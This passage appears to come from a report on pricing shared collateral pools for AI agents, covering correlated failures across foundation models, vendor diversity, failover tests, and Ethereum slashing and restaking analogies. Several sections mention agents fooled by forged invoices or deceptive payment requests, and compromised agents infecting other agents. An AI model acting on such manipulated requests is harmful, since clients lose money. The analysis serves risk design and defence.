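In the pool with two models, members lock up $48.1 million, at a cost of $4.8 million a year, to cover expected losses of $1 million. A user of the popular model pays about $5,300 a year for its stake, which is less than the $10,000 it would pay to post its own $100,000 bond. But some agents don't earn enough to justify either expense.

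Members could reduce the cost by investing the stakes, but the money may then be unavailable when the pool needs it. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) reports that after an attack on the blockchain service KelpDAO in April 2026, almost all the money in one of the main markets of Aave, a lending platform, was out on loan. For four days, lenders could not withdraw $1.89 billion. A pool that had lent out its stakes there could not have paid claims that week. The paper's design therefore keeps part of the fund in cash and can count investments at less than their market value.

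They mainly study the money that agents need for payments, where pooling also helps less when agents need money at the same time. In experiments with bursty, correlated demand, their system reduced idle money by 52% to 77% compared with giving each agent a separate wallet.

A pool can also reduce the cost by covering less. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as the failure of an upstream model provider. If the example pool did this, it would need only about $1,350 per agent, but its members would have no cover for the defects that cause 40% of their expected losses.

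Large stakes also exclude small operators. A large company may be able to lock up $52,700 for each of its agents, while a start-up with one agent may not have the cash. Simply giving small operators a discount would leave the fund short, and theory gives little support for doing so. In the model of Wang and colleagues, small members should post more collateral per unit of business than large ones, because a large member bears more of the consequences of its own risk-taking. Scaling the stake to the cover would be safer. An agent whose losses cannot exceed $10,000 needs about a tenth of the stake, or $5,300. An outside investor could also post the stake for a yearly fee.

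### Calls after a shock

A mutual can lock up less money in advance and charge its members after a loss, as clearing houses do. *Central Counterparty Risk* (2012) explains that when a default uses up shared money, the surviving members must refill the fund, at once in some clearing houses and within about 30 days in others. Each pays a fixed share, however badly its own business is doing.

Suppose the agent pool, without bonds, holds only $20 million when the popular model fails. It owes $36.4 million, so it must collect $16.4 million from the 636 agents that have not failed, or about $25,800 each. Refilling the fund to $20 million would cost each of them another $31,500. But 537 of them run on the faulty model, so their operators may have switched them off and their clients may be leaving. If none of those 537 can pay, the 99 surviving users of the second model would each owe $166,000 just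 to cover the shortfall, which is more than any one agent can lose.

Calls work much better after a defect in the second model. The loss is $4.6 million, or about $4,800 for each surviving agent, and nearly all the survivors use the model that still works. The pool should therefore lock up enough collateral in advance to cover a failure of its most common model, and rely on calls for losses that leave most members unharmed.

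Members also need to know the most they could owe. In GlobalCapital's *Uncapped Default Fund Could Hurt Clearing Members* (2012), Robert Lee of Deutsche Bank argued that clearing houses should cap their calls on members for more money, because uncapped calls spread a clearing house's failure to its members. With a cap, some losses may go unpaid, so the pool should state in advance what claimants will receive if the money runs out.

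### Harm that money cannot repair

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no capital buffer can replace preventing irreversible harm. Capital works for banks because a bank's losses are in money, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss, and later income can make up for a loss. An agent can cause several kinds of harm at once that have no common unit, such as a lost payment and a leaked customer record, and no reserve can make the leaked record secret again.

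They also prove a result about controls that act after the agent has decided what to do. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least θ and happens with probability p. If those controls cannot stop it, the expected shortfall is at least:

θ × min{1, p/α}

α is the share of worst outcomes. In the example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and α is 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at least $29,700, while the firm's limit is $2,500. No amount of review or rollback can bring the risk within that limit, so the firm has to make the action impossible, for instance by withholding the permission it requires.

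The proof depends on review never catching the irreversible action, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review stopped at least 92% of such actions, the minimum would fall below $2,500. But the average loss in their simulation was $148,000, and at that level review would have to stop more than 98% of them to have the same effect.

For a collateral pool, the argument holds for some harms but is too broad for others. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can reverse as irreversible harm. But a client who loses $100,000 that way and receives $100,000 from the pool has recovered most of what it lost, even though the thief keeps the money. Collateral can therefore compensate for the losses in the example, which are of this kind. It cannot compensate for leaked medical records or an injury, so a pool should require prevention of those harms as a condition of membership instead of asking for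 a larger stake.

Prevention can also pay for itself where collateral works. Suppose a hard limit on payments prevented losses from half of the agents hit by the popular model's defect. The shared layer could then be $17 million smaller. Each user of that model would save about $1,900 a year in capital costs and $200 in expected losses, so a safeguard would be worth buying if it cost less than about $2,100 a year.

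### When each agent might as well post the full loss

An agent on its own must post the full $100,000, as before. If all the agents share one model with a once-a-century defect, each agent's stake is roughly $100,000 times the fraction of agents the defect reaches. Pooling therefore saves about 60% of the capital when the defect reaches 40% of agents, about 10% when it reaches 90%, and nothing when it reaches all of them.

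In practice, the break-even point comes earlier. If checking claims and running the pool cost $1,000 a year per agent, that is the same as the cost of locking up another $10,000 at 10% a year, so pooling would stop being worthwhile at a reach of about 90%. It can also stop being worthwhile if the designer is so unsure of the reach that the margin has to cover a total failure, because each agent must then post $100,000 whatever the true reach is.

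Pooling can become useless even when the failure correlation is far below 1. This happens when one event can make every member fail, and its yearly chance is at least as large as the fraction of years that make up the worst case the pool must survive. In the earlier case where all agents failed together about once in 630 years, the correlation was only 0.16, but a pool that had to survive its worst 0.1% of years would need the full $100,000 per agent.

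In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, pooling reduced the capital each agent needed even when all the agents shared a model. An agent alone needed $2,245. In a pool of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model. The shared-model figure is about five times the independent one, but only about a third of what an agent needed alone. This conflicts with Nagaraj and Lee's statement that agents on one model get no credit for diversification.

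## Whether spreading agents across models and vendors restores pooling

If the 1,000 agents ran on four equally popular foundation models instead of one, and no single event could hit two of the models, the pool would need about $12,100 of collateral per agent instead of $40,400. That is still about six times the $1,900 it would need if agents failed independently. If half of the shock probability came from events that hit all four vendors at once, the pool would need about $26,100 per agent. The reduction in collateral for using several vendors should therefore depend mainly on how often their systems fail for the same reason.

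### Four model families instead of one

Suppose four model families each have 250 agents and their own 1% yearly chance of a defect that makes 40% of those agents fail. As before, each agent's total chance of failure is 1%. A defect in one family costs the pool about $10.5 million, roughly a quarter of what a defect in the single shared model cost. But with four families, the pool faces a year with a defect about once every 25 years instead of once a century.

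Two or more families have defects in about 0.06% of years, and losses in those years average $20.5 million. The rest of the worst 1% of years are the costliest quarter of the years with one defect. In most of those, more than 40% of the agents in the affected family happen to fail, so losses average $11.6 million. The average loss across the worst 1% of years is therefore $12.1 million, or $12,100 per agent.

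If half of the shock probability comes from an event that hits every vendor at once, that common event has a 0.5% yearly chance, as does each family's own defect. No individual agent is riskier than before. The common event hits 40% of the whole pool and costs $40.4 million. Years with that event make up half of the worst 1% of years. Losses in the other half average $11.8 million, so the average loss across the worst 1% is $26.1 million.

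| Pool of 1,000 agents | Largest likely event | Standard deviation of the average loss | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | None | $315 | $1,900 |
| Four families, separate shocks | $10.5 million, every 25 years | $2,000 | $12,100 |
| Four families, half of the shock probability common | $40.4 million, every 200 years | $3,100 | $26,100 |
| One family | $40.4 million, every 100 years | $4,000 | $40,400 |

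Between these cases, the collateral requirement rises almost linearly, by about $2,800 per agent for each tenth of the shock probability that becomes common. Adding vendors helps only with the shocks that stay separate. Ten equal families with separate shocks would require about $6,900 per agent. If half of the shock probability were common, even an unlimited number of vendors would still require about $20,600 per agent.

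A stricter standard can remove the benefit of spreading agents across models. If a very large pool had to survive its worst 0.1% of years, and half of the shock probability came from events that hit all the models at once, such an event would occur in every one of those years. The pool would then need roughly as much collateral as if all its agents ran on a single model.

### Unequal shares

Few pools will be evenly divided among model families, since three providers supply most deployments. The concentration index H, used earlier to measure how unevenly cover was spread over members, can also be applied to model families. It is then the sum of the families' squared shares, which is 1 for a single family and 0.25 for four equal ones. When shocks are separate across families, the variance of the pool's loss is nearly proportional to H.

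| Shares of the families | H | Standard deviation of the average loss | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | $4,000 | $40,400 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.82 | $3,600 | $36,400 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | $2,900 | $28,600 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | $2,800 | $21,600 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | $2,200 | $16,800 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | $2,000 | $12,100 |

The index H is a poor guide to the worst years. A pool split equally between two families needs $7,000 less per agent than a pool of four families with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, although H is almost the same for both. When one family is clearly the largest, it has a defect in all of the worst 1% of years, and the requirement per agent is close to that family's share times $40,400 plus everyone else's share times $1,000. A designer should therefore look at the largest share as well as H.

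### Independent programs that failed together

Engineers had the same argument about ordinary software in the 1980s. In multiversion programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority result. This could make the system very reliable if the versions failed independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about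 ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Some of these joint failures involved programs from both universities.

The published counts imply an average failure correlation of only about 0.018 between two versions, but a typical pair still failed together about 36 times as often as it would have by chance. In a pool of 1,000 agents, the same correlation would reduce the effective number of independent agents to about 53.

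Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate will still tend to go wrong in the same places. Let d(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and let p be the average of d over all inputs. For two versions written independently:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(d)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others, so each version fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

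Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance can be negative. If method B had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two versions would never fail together, which is better than independence. For anyone buying diversity, then, hiring a second team matters less than finding one that has trouble with different cases.

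Supporters of multiversion programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis at UCLA, objected that students working without an industrial process were a poor test of the method. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently and had not called the method useless. Their data support that reply, since a majority vote among three of the versions fails, on average, about 19 times less often than a single version. Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that several versions can therefore be a better investment than one very good one.

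That 19-fold gain requires an operator to run several models on the same case and act on the majority decision, at several times the running cost. A collateral pool doesn't get the gain merely by having members on different models. The members don't vote on each other's decisions, so one member's correct payment doesn't help another member's client.

### What different vendors still have in common

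Having different vendors is weak evidence that two models are separate. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published link between the two models. A pool that grouped models by vendor would have put them in separate families.

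In a simulated job market, the same researchers had up to 20 employers each rank applicants with a randomly chosen language model, then interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement was probably correct, because all the employers were filling the same job and some applicants didn't suit it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than of different models making the same decisions.

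There are also reasons to expect models from different vendors to make the same mistakes. Vendors train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, training models to give the answers people prefer made their errors more alike. Competing vendors may also rent the same computing centre, and their customers may connect through the same software package. Even if a vendor avoided all of this, some cases, such as an invoice with a convincing forged letterhead, would be difficult for any model.

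Insurers have begun to distinguish between concentration and correlation in AI risk. On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of how AI losses could spread between companies. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the study's two mechanisms. Concentration means many companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even with no common provider and no outage. Switching providers can reduce concentration without reducing correlation.

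Correlation is also harder to notice. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the link may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies. An outage appears on a status page within minutes, but if two purchasing agents from different vendors accept the same kind of forged invoice, the only sign is two separate claims.

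The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. A defect at one known vendor would probably belong in the second zone, which covers identifiable causes that can affect many companies. An undiscovered weakness shared by all the models would be closer to the fourth, where the cause and scale are hard to determine in advance. Cueto notes that risks can move between zones as companies adopt AI more widely or improve their controls.

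A pool cannot use the study to determine how much of its shock probability is common. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study examines vulnerabilities but does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announced the study, likewise warns only that failures "could spread". The distinction between the two mechanisms is useful to a designer, who would still need other evidence to choose between $12,100 and $26,100.

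### Training models to make different mistakes

Littlewood and Miller's result suggests building models whose hard cases differ. Cohen and colleagues study when a developer with only one dataset can do this. Their benchmark is a set of k models, each trained on a separate, independent sample. If each model has a chance q of getting a given case wrong, all k get it wrong with chance q^k. For three models with a 10% chance each, that is 1 in 1,000.

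Models trained on a single dataset can sometimes fail almost independently. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values, and when an error depends mostly on those choices, training again with new ones gives another real chance of success. Cohen and colleagues prove that joint failures fall exponentially with the number of runs if the training method is replicable, which means that it would usually produce the same model from a different sample if the random choices stayed the same. The data rarely cause the errors of such a method, so the random choices must cause most of them.

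More runs don't help when the data contain no example of a rare case. A dataset just large enough to contain one invoice of a rare type on average has a 37% chance of containing none, and reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes about seven times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of growth in the data required.

A developer can also split one dataset in half and train a model on each half. This can reduce how often both models fail, averaged over all cases, but it doesn't guarantee protection for any particular rare case.

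These theorems concern programs that learn to answer yes or no, and a foundation model does far more. A pool also can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can ask vendors how much of their training data is their own. It can then give more credit to a model trained for a narrow task on separate records than to another general model trained on public text.

### A floor without a shared model

Even if every agent ran on a different model with no shared defects, the agents could still fail together by responding to one another. Nagaraj and Lee prove this in Theorem 2.18. They assume that each agent takes on a share λ of the other agents' average loss, as in the earlier formula for mutual response, but λ now rises from λ₀ in calm years to λ₁ in stressed years, which have probability c. No shared shock hits the agents directly, and their own losses are independent with mean μ.

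The proof takes three steps:

1. Fix the type of year. The average loss is then the average of the agents' own losses divided by 1 − λ.
2. Let the pool grow. The average of the own losses approaches μ, so the average loss approaches v₀ = μ/(1 − λ₀) in calm years and v₁ = μ/(1 − λ₁) in stressed ones.
3. Calculate the expected shortfall of a loss that can take only these two values. If c is at most α, the share of years treated as the worst, the result is:

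ES_α(A) → v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) × c/α

This exceeds the expected loss by (v₁ − v₀) × c(1 − α)/α, and adding members doesn't change that excess. The separate losses average out, but every agent's response to the others rises at the same time.

The theorem assumes that all agents respond to the same average in the same proportion, that λ stays below 1, and that each agent's own losses have finite variance and don't depend on whether the year is stressed. It also assumes that all agents face the same stressed or calm environment, so they share a common factor even without a common supplier. The crucial assumption is that agents defer to each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. The trading experiment by Hansen and Lee didn't compare calm conditions with stressed ones.

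The theorem proves that the floor exists, but it may be small. Suppose μ is $900, and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in a stressed year that comes once a century. The average loss per agent is $1,000 in calm years and $1,800 in the stressed year, far less than the $12,100 caused by vendor defects in the four-family pool. To reach $12,100, λ would have to rise to about 0.93, meaning that agents in a crisis would pass on nearly all of one another's losses. Deference seems more dangerous when it worsens a vendor's defect, since a λ of 0.5 in the year of the defect would roughly double the loss.

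Using more models does nothing to remove this floor. Dividing the agents into groups that respond only to their own members would help if each group's stress were independent, and more groups would help more. Nagaraj and Lee concede that independence is a strong condition, because market-wide disorder would stress all the groups together. A simpler control is to design agents that don't become more deferential under pressure, for example by making a purchasing agent pause when unsure instead of copying other buyers. Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing the conjecture by repeating the trading experiment with less time or conflicting information. If λ didn't change, the floor would disappear from the calculation.

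### What diversity gains

Even in the pessimistic four-family case, each agent needs $14,300 less collateral than with a single model. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that saves $1,430 per agent each year. If the shocks are fully separate, the annual saving is about $2,830. A pool that gave no credit for diversity because vendors share some weaknesses would overcharge its members.

Diversity can also stop a failure from spreading. In the earlier example, each compromised agent dealt with 20 others and infected two of them on average (R = 2), and a large outbreak reached 80% of the pool. If the attack works on only one of four equal-sized families and agents deal with partners at random, five of the 20 are vulnerable. R falls to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. If the attack works half as well on the other families, R is 1.25 and a large outbreak still reaches about 34% of the pool.

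Nagaraj and Lee expect spreading agents across model families to protect better against technical attacks than against persuasion. Attackers write a deceptive message for a task rather than for a particular piece of software, as they would an exploit, so a false payment request may fool many models. Even complete separation between families limits only an outbreak that starts in one place, and an attacker who can compromise an agent in each family at the beginning gets around it.

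Failover, or switching to a backup when the main model fails, also helps. If it saves half of the agents that a vendor's shock would otherwise hit, the requirement in the pool with four families and separate shocks falls from $12,100 to about $6,700 per agent. A working backup is then slightly more valuable than increasing the number of families from four to ten.

### What diversity costs

Moving from one model to four equal families takes three quarters of the agents off the original model, and the alternatives may be worse. If the shocks are separate, the pool still benefits as long as the new models' yearly failure rate is no more than about 3.4 percentage points above the original's. If half of the shock probability is common, that margin shrinks to about 1.7 points. More accurate models share more of their errors, but a pool that chose weaker models for that reason would exchange rare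 large losses for frequent small ones, and its members' clients would have more grounds for complaint.

Each extra vendor also adds an account, a set of access keys and an update schedule to secure. If each additional connection has a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100,000 breach, a backup adds $100 a year to an agent's expected loss, which is small compared with what a good backup saves. The larger danger is the software that manages the switching, such as LiteLLM in the earlier inventory. If all four model families use the same gateway, a malicious version of it could affect them all at once, however different the models are.

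The Gradient Institute advises varying models, training approaches, prompts and reasoning methods, but accepts that this may reduce efficiency or make individual agents less consistent. A client may notice if its agent approves a refund on Monday but refuses an identical one on Tuesday because the backup has taken over.

Backups can also concentrate risk. Suppose the three smaller vendors' customers all choose the market leader as their backup, and the leader's customers all choose the same rival. Any one vendor's failure then sends 250 agents to a provider that already serves 250. In the worst case, the extra load brings down the backup too, and 40% of the agents in both families fail. The pool would then need about $22,300 per agent, nearly twice as much as with no failover. Each operator would have made a sensible choice, and only the pool could see the problem. It could limit how many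 members may name the same backup, or ask them to reserve capacity in advance.

### Tests for a second source

A pool should give a lower stake for a second source only after testing it. Zurich and St. Gallen recommend that companies test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives or continue critical work without AI. A pool needs stricter tests, because it has to know whether two sources fail separately as well as whether the switch works:

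1. **Compare what they depend on.** The operator lists the origin of both models, along with their cloud regions, gateways, software packages and access keys. Two products built on the same underlying model count as one source.
2. **Test both on hard cases.** The pool collects cases from past claims and near misses, adds recent attacks, and counts how often the backup fails where the main model failed. If the backup succeeds on all of 300 such cases, the pool can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of cases like them.
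3. **Cut off the main model without notice.** The test should happen in the middle of real tasks and should disable the usual gateway and keys too. The backup must finish the work correctly without repeating a payment that has already gone out.
4. **Leave the main model running but make it wrong.** In a test account, the pool inserts a false bank account number into the model's output. A separate check has to stop the payment or trigger the switch, because a failover system that only watches for outages will do neither.
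5. **Switch everyone at once.** All members that name the same backup move to it together, at a busy time of day. If that is too disruptive, the provider can show reserved capacity for the combined load.

A member should repeat the tests whenever either model or the gateway changes, since a new version can undo an old result.

The discount should match what the member has proved. A backup that passes only the outage test should reduce only the part of the stake that covers outages. A different main model that passes the dependency and hard-case tests can count as a separate family, but the pool should still treat some of its shock probability as common to all families, because no test can check for a flaw that nobody has found. If a tenth of the probability is common, the four-family pool needs about $14,900 per agent. Until members have taken the tests, it is more cautious to assume that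 half is common, which raises the figure to $26,100.

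## Checking existing staking and agent-collateral schemes for joint failure

Ethereum charges its members more when many of them break the rules at the same time. The main proposals for agents base each agent's stake on its own risk. If the single-model pool copied either approach unchanged, it would not be guaranteed enough money for the year in which about 404 of the 1,000 agents fail and the pool owes $40.4 million.

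### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum depends on validators, computers whose owners lock up ether and earn rewards for proposing and voting on new blocks. If a validator signs two conflicting votes or blocks, Ethereum takes 1/4096 of its balance at once and starts removing it from the network, which takes about 36 days. About 18 days in, Ethereum takes a second amount, the correlation penalty:

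Penalty = balance × min(3 × slashed stake / total stake, 1)

The slashed stake includes that of every validator slashed within 18 days before or after this validator's offence. *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from the staking company Figment, gives an example in which 5% of all stake is slashed in that window and each offender loses 15% of its balance. Each offender also loses about 0.05 ether for the votes it misses while it waits to leave.

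| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty | Total loss for a validator with 32 ether |
|---|---|---|
| One validator alone | Almost 0% | 0.06 ether |
| 1% | 3% | 1.0 ether |
| 5% | 15% | 4.9 ether |
| 20% | 60% | 19.3 ether |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ether |

Nearly all of a large slashing penalty now depends on what other validators did. Before the 2025 Pectra upgrade, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ether, according to Rated's *slashing penalties*.

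The rule has had little real use. Ethereum's developers raised the multiplier from one to two and then to three. eth2book's *Part 2* records no correlation penalty above zero, at least under the lower multipliers. The older calculation rounded down to whole ether, so at today's multiplier a validator with 32 ether would have paid nothing extra unless about 1% of all stake was slashed with it.

The rule exists because simultaneous offences suggest an attack, or one owner behind many validators. Splitting a large holding among many accounts doesn't help the owner, because one mistake is likely to affect them all. But the penalty is the same whatever the cause. If a bug in popular software made a third of validators sign twice, each of those validators would lose its whole stake, even if its operator's only mistake was choosing that software.

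The rule has a more basic problem as a model for a collateral pool. It is meant to deter offences, so Ethereum destroys the ether it confiscates, and only the offenders pay. Suppose the single-model pool copied the formula with stakes of $40,400 and a window of one year. In an ordinary year six agents fail, which is 0.6% of the pool, so each loses 1.8% of its stake. The pool collects about $4,400 and owes $600,000. In a shock year the 404 failed agents lose their entire stakes, which raises $16.3 million of the $40.4 million owed. The other 60% has to come from agents that did not fail. A correlation penalty could still be a useful charge on top of ordinary slashing, but it cannot replace the shared layer.

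### Whether validators changed their software

Ethereum's validators can choose among several programs, called clients, that different teams write to the same specification. Each validator needs an execution client to process transactions and a consensus client to handle voting. If the penalty worked as intended, operators would avoid the most popular clients.

For a long time, node operators didn't diversify their clients despite Ethereum's correlation penalty. In early 2024, The Defiant's *Ethereum Software Client Centralization Sparks Concern* reported that the execution client Geth ran on 84% of nodes, up from 63.9% a year earlier, though the penalty had been in force that whole year. A bug in Nethermind, a smaller rival, had just taken validators offline for about four hours, and people began to ask what the same fault in Geth would do. Blockworks found that 6% of node operators had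 changed their execution client within a week.

Geth's share has since fallen substantially. *Client diversity* (2025), a page on ethereum.org, describes the improvement as of October 2025, and its charts put Geth at 41% and Nethermind at 38%. stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* puts Geth higher, at about 50%, but also shows a decline.

It is hard to credit the slashing penalty with the fall in Geth's share, because the same rule applied while the share was rising, and nobody seems to have tested its effect separately from that of the public alarm in early 2024. The rule also does not directly target a fault in Geth, which would be more likely to put validators offline or on a wrong version of the chain than to make them sign twice. More recently, *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* reports that few validators switched clients even when the consensus client Prysm had an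 outage around the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025.

The cap in the formula weakens the incentive further, because the penalty reaches 100% once a third of the stake fails. An operator who switches from a client with an 84% share to one with 40% therefore faces the same worst case. Among consensus clients, Lighthouse has about 43%, Prysm 31% and Teku 14%. If those were shares of stake and a bug made every user of one client sign twice, the penalties would be 100%, 93% and 42%, so a Lighthouse operator would have to move to Teku to reduce the penalty much.

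*Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* also questions whether a penalty that applies only in a very rare attack would influence everyday choices. *EIP-7716*, a proposal by dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), would therefore penalize ordinary outages too. A validator that misses a vote would pay a larger penalty, up to a cap, when the amount of stake offline at that moment is high relative to a slow-moving average. An agent pool could apply similar penalties to minor incidents, such as a rejected payment that caused no loss. Operators would then pay several times a year for using the same model as many others, and the pool would learn which incidents tend to coincide.

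### One stake behind several promises

Restaking lets the owner of staked ether pledge it again to other services, such as data storage, and earn a fee from each. In earlier designs for EigenLayer, the best-known restaking system, the same stake could back every service that its operator joined. The current design, Unique Stake, reserves each part of a stake for one service. The same choice could arise with agent collateral, because an operator may want to use one deposit for several agents or in several pools.

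Zhang and colleagues separate the amount promised from the chance that the promises fail together. If all promises have the same failure chance and the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total claims is:

Var(L) = σ²G² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

G is gross exposure, the total of all promises backed by the stake. H is the concentration index from earlier, here the sum of the squares of each promise's share of G. σ² is the variance of the claim from a one-unit promise. Spreading G more evenly across the promises lowers H but does not change the part that depends on ρ. Promising more raises G, and the variance of total claims grows with G².

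In their example, a pool has one unit of capital to back three services. It can give each service a third of the unit, which makes G 1, or pledge the whole unit to all three, which makes G 3. H is one third either way. The second pool has three times the expected claims and nine times the variance of the first, although counting services would make them look equally diversified. With the single-model pool's correlation of 0.16, dividing the stake reduces the variance to 0.44σ², compared with σ² for a single service, while pledging it three times raises the variance to 3.96σ². If all three services fail, the second pool has one unit of capital to cover three units of claims.

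Reusing the same collateral across pools can be reasonable when the pools fail independently. Suppose three pools of 1,000 agents each share one fund of $40.4 million, and each pool runs on a different model with its own once-a-century defect. Two or more pools would need the fund in the same year only about once in 3,400 years, so sharing it works like ordinary pooling on a larger scale. If all three pools run on the same model, they claim on the fund together once a century, and claimants receive about 33 cents on the dollar.

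Zhang and colleagues also ran a stress test on invented data. Four pools of capital competed for fixed rewards from twelve services, each with a failure chance of roughly 2.5% to 7%. They gradually raised the reuse cap, the maximum number of times a pool could pledge the same capital, from one to twelve. They did this for nearly independent failures, for failures clustered by shared operators, software and clouds, and for failures driven by a strong factor common to every service.

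| Dependence between services | Growth in reward | Growth in expected shortfall, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly independent | 3.00 times | 4.60 times |
| Clustered | 2.85 times | 4.45 times |
| Strong common factor | 2.47 times | 3.77 times |

The last row has the smallest multiples, but reuse is not safest when failures are strongly linked. Each multiple is relative to its own row's level without reuse, and the linked case starts from a worse level. The pools pledged their capital 3.96 times on average, though the rules allowed twelve. In all three cases, tail loss per unit of reward rose by a little over half, so a pool that limits reuse only after it finds a shared dependency would act too late. Tail losses are measured as claims before anyone decides who goes unpaid, so they can exceed the capital behind them.

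Competition among the pools led them to take on more exposure, which raised expected shortfall by about a quarter. With total capital fixed at four units and a cap of two, four rival pools took on 7.8 units of exposure, while a planner who ignored rewards taken from rivals would have chosen 6.4. Each pool has a reason to take a share of rewards before the others do, so a fund manager who judges a restaking pool by its own caution could miss this added risk.

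Better estimates of correlation helped only modestly. A pool that ignored correlation when choosing services had 6.3% more variance under a strong common factor and about 1% more under clustering. With only 250 observations, a fitted model could do worse than assuming no correlation. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a range of scenarios based on known shared suppliers. This seems right for agents too, since no pool has anywhere near 250 observations of shared failures.

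### When lost stake makes an attack pay

Collateral also deters theft if a thief would forfeit more than the theft brings in. In *Robust Restaking Networks*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) examine what happens to this protection after some stake suddenly disappears, for example through a software error. They assume that any group of validators able to attack a set of services has at stake at least 1 + γ times what the attack would earn, where γ is a buffer.

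The core of the argument is short. Let X be the stake lost in the accident, and Y the stake of the validators who then find an attack worthwhile. For the attack to pay, its profit must exceed Y. Before the accident, both groups together could have carried out the same attack, so the buffer guarantees that X + Y is at least (1 + γ) times the profit, and therefore more than (1 + γ)Y. This means that Y is less than X/γ. The total loss is then at most:

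X + Y ≤ (1 + 1/γ) × X

With a 10% buffer, an accident that destroys 0.1% of all stake can lead to a loss of at most 1.1%. The bound also holds when one attack makes another possible, and Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that no tighter bound is possible.

The result is much more reassuring for small accidents than for the kind in the example. If a defect wipes out 40% of the stake, the bound rules out a total loss only when stakes exceed attack profits by more than two thirds. With a 10% buffer, the bound no longer rules one out if an accident destroys more than about 9% of the stake.

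A service can also become vulnerable when a validator it never relied on loses its stake. In one of their examples, three validators each stake one unit, and each of three services is backed by a different pair of them. An attacker can earn one unit from each service, but only if all of that service's validators cooperate. If one validator disappears, the other two control all three services and can attack them together, earning three units and forfeiting two. One of those services did not rely on the missing validator and is still backed by two units, twice what an attack on it alone would earn.

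This matters for a pool of agents when operators can profit from their agents' failures, and less when the pool covers only honest mistakes. But once an operator's deposit has been spent on a vendor's defect, the operator has little left to lose by diverting a client's payment, so the pool should suspend payment permissions until the operator refills the deposit.

### Stakes that fall in value with the event

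Many blockchain schemes collect stakes in a token, and the token's price may fall in the same event that produces the claims. Traders call this wrong-way risk. It is most obvious when the token belongs to the platform where the agents work. If a defect made 40% of the agents lose clients' money, people would have a reason to sell the token just as the pool had to sell its own holdings to pay claims in dollars.

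If the token price falls by a fraction d during the event, a pool that will owe C dollars needs tokens worth C / (1 − d) beforehand. With a 50% fall, the single-model pool would need tokens worth $80.8 million at the start to pay what it owes in its shock year.

A margin based on ordinary price swings can be far too small. Suppose the pool allows for a 20% fall because the token rarely drops further in a month, and so holds $50.5 million in tokens. After a 50% fall it has $25.3 million, enough for less than two thirds of the claims. The margin has to cover how far the price falls when the agents fail. If the token halved once every ten years for unrelated reasons, that would coincide with the defect only once in 1,000 years, but if the defect itself causes the fall, they coincide whenever the defect occurs.

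Price falls also reduce the margin that deters theft. If stakes are 10% larger than attack profits, a 9.1% fall in the token's price removes that margin for every staker at once, provided that the stolen assets keep their value.

Paying claims in the token avoids a formal shortfall, but the claimant bears the loss if the token's price falls. The email assistant described at the start had a deposit of 1 ether, which always covers ten payments of 0.1 ether. If the price of ether halves, each user receives half as many dollars for the same breach. Dollars or short-term government debt are safer for a pool that covers losses in dollars. A dollar-backed token removes most of the price risk but makes the pool depend on the issuer, which belongs in the inventory with the other shared suppliers.

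### The Agentic Risk Standard

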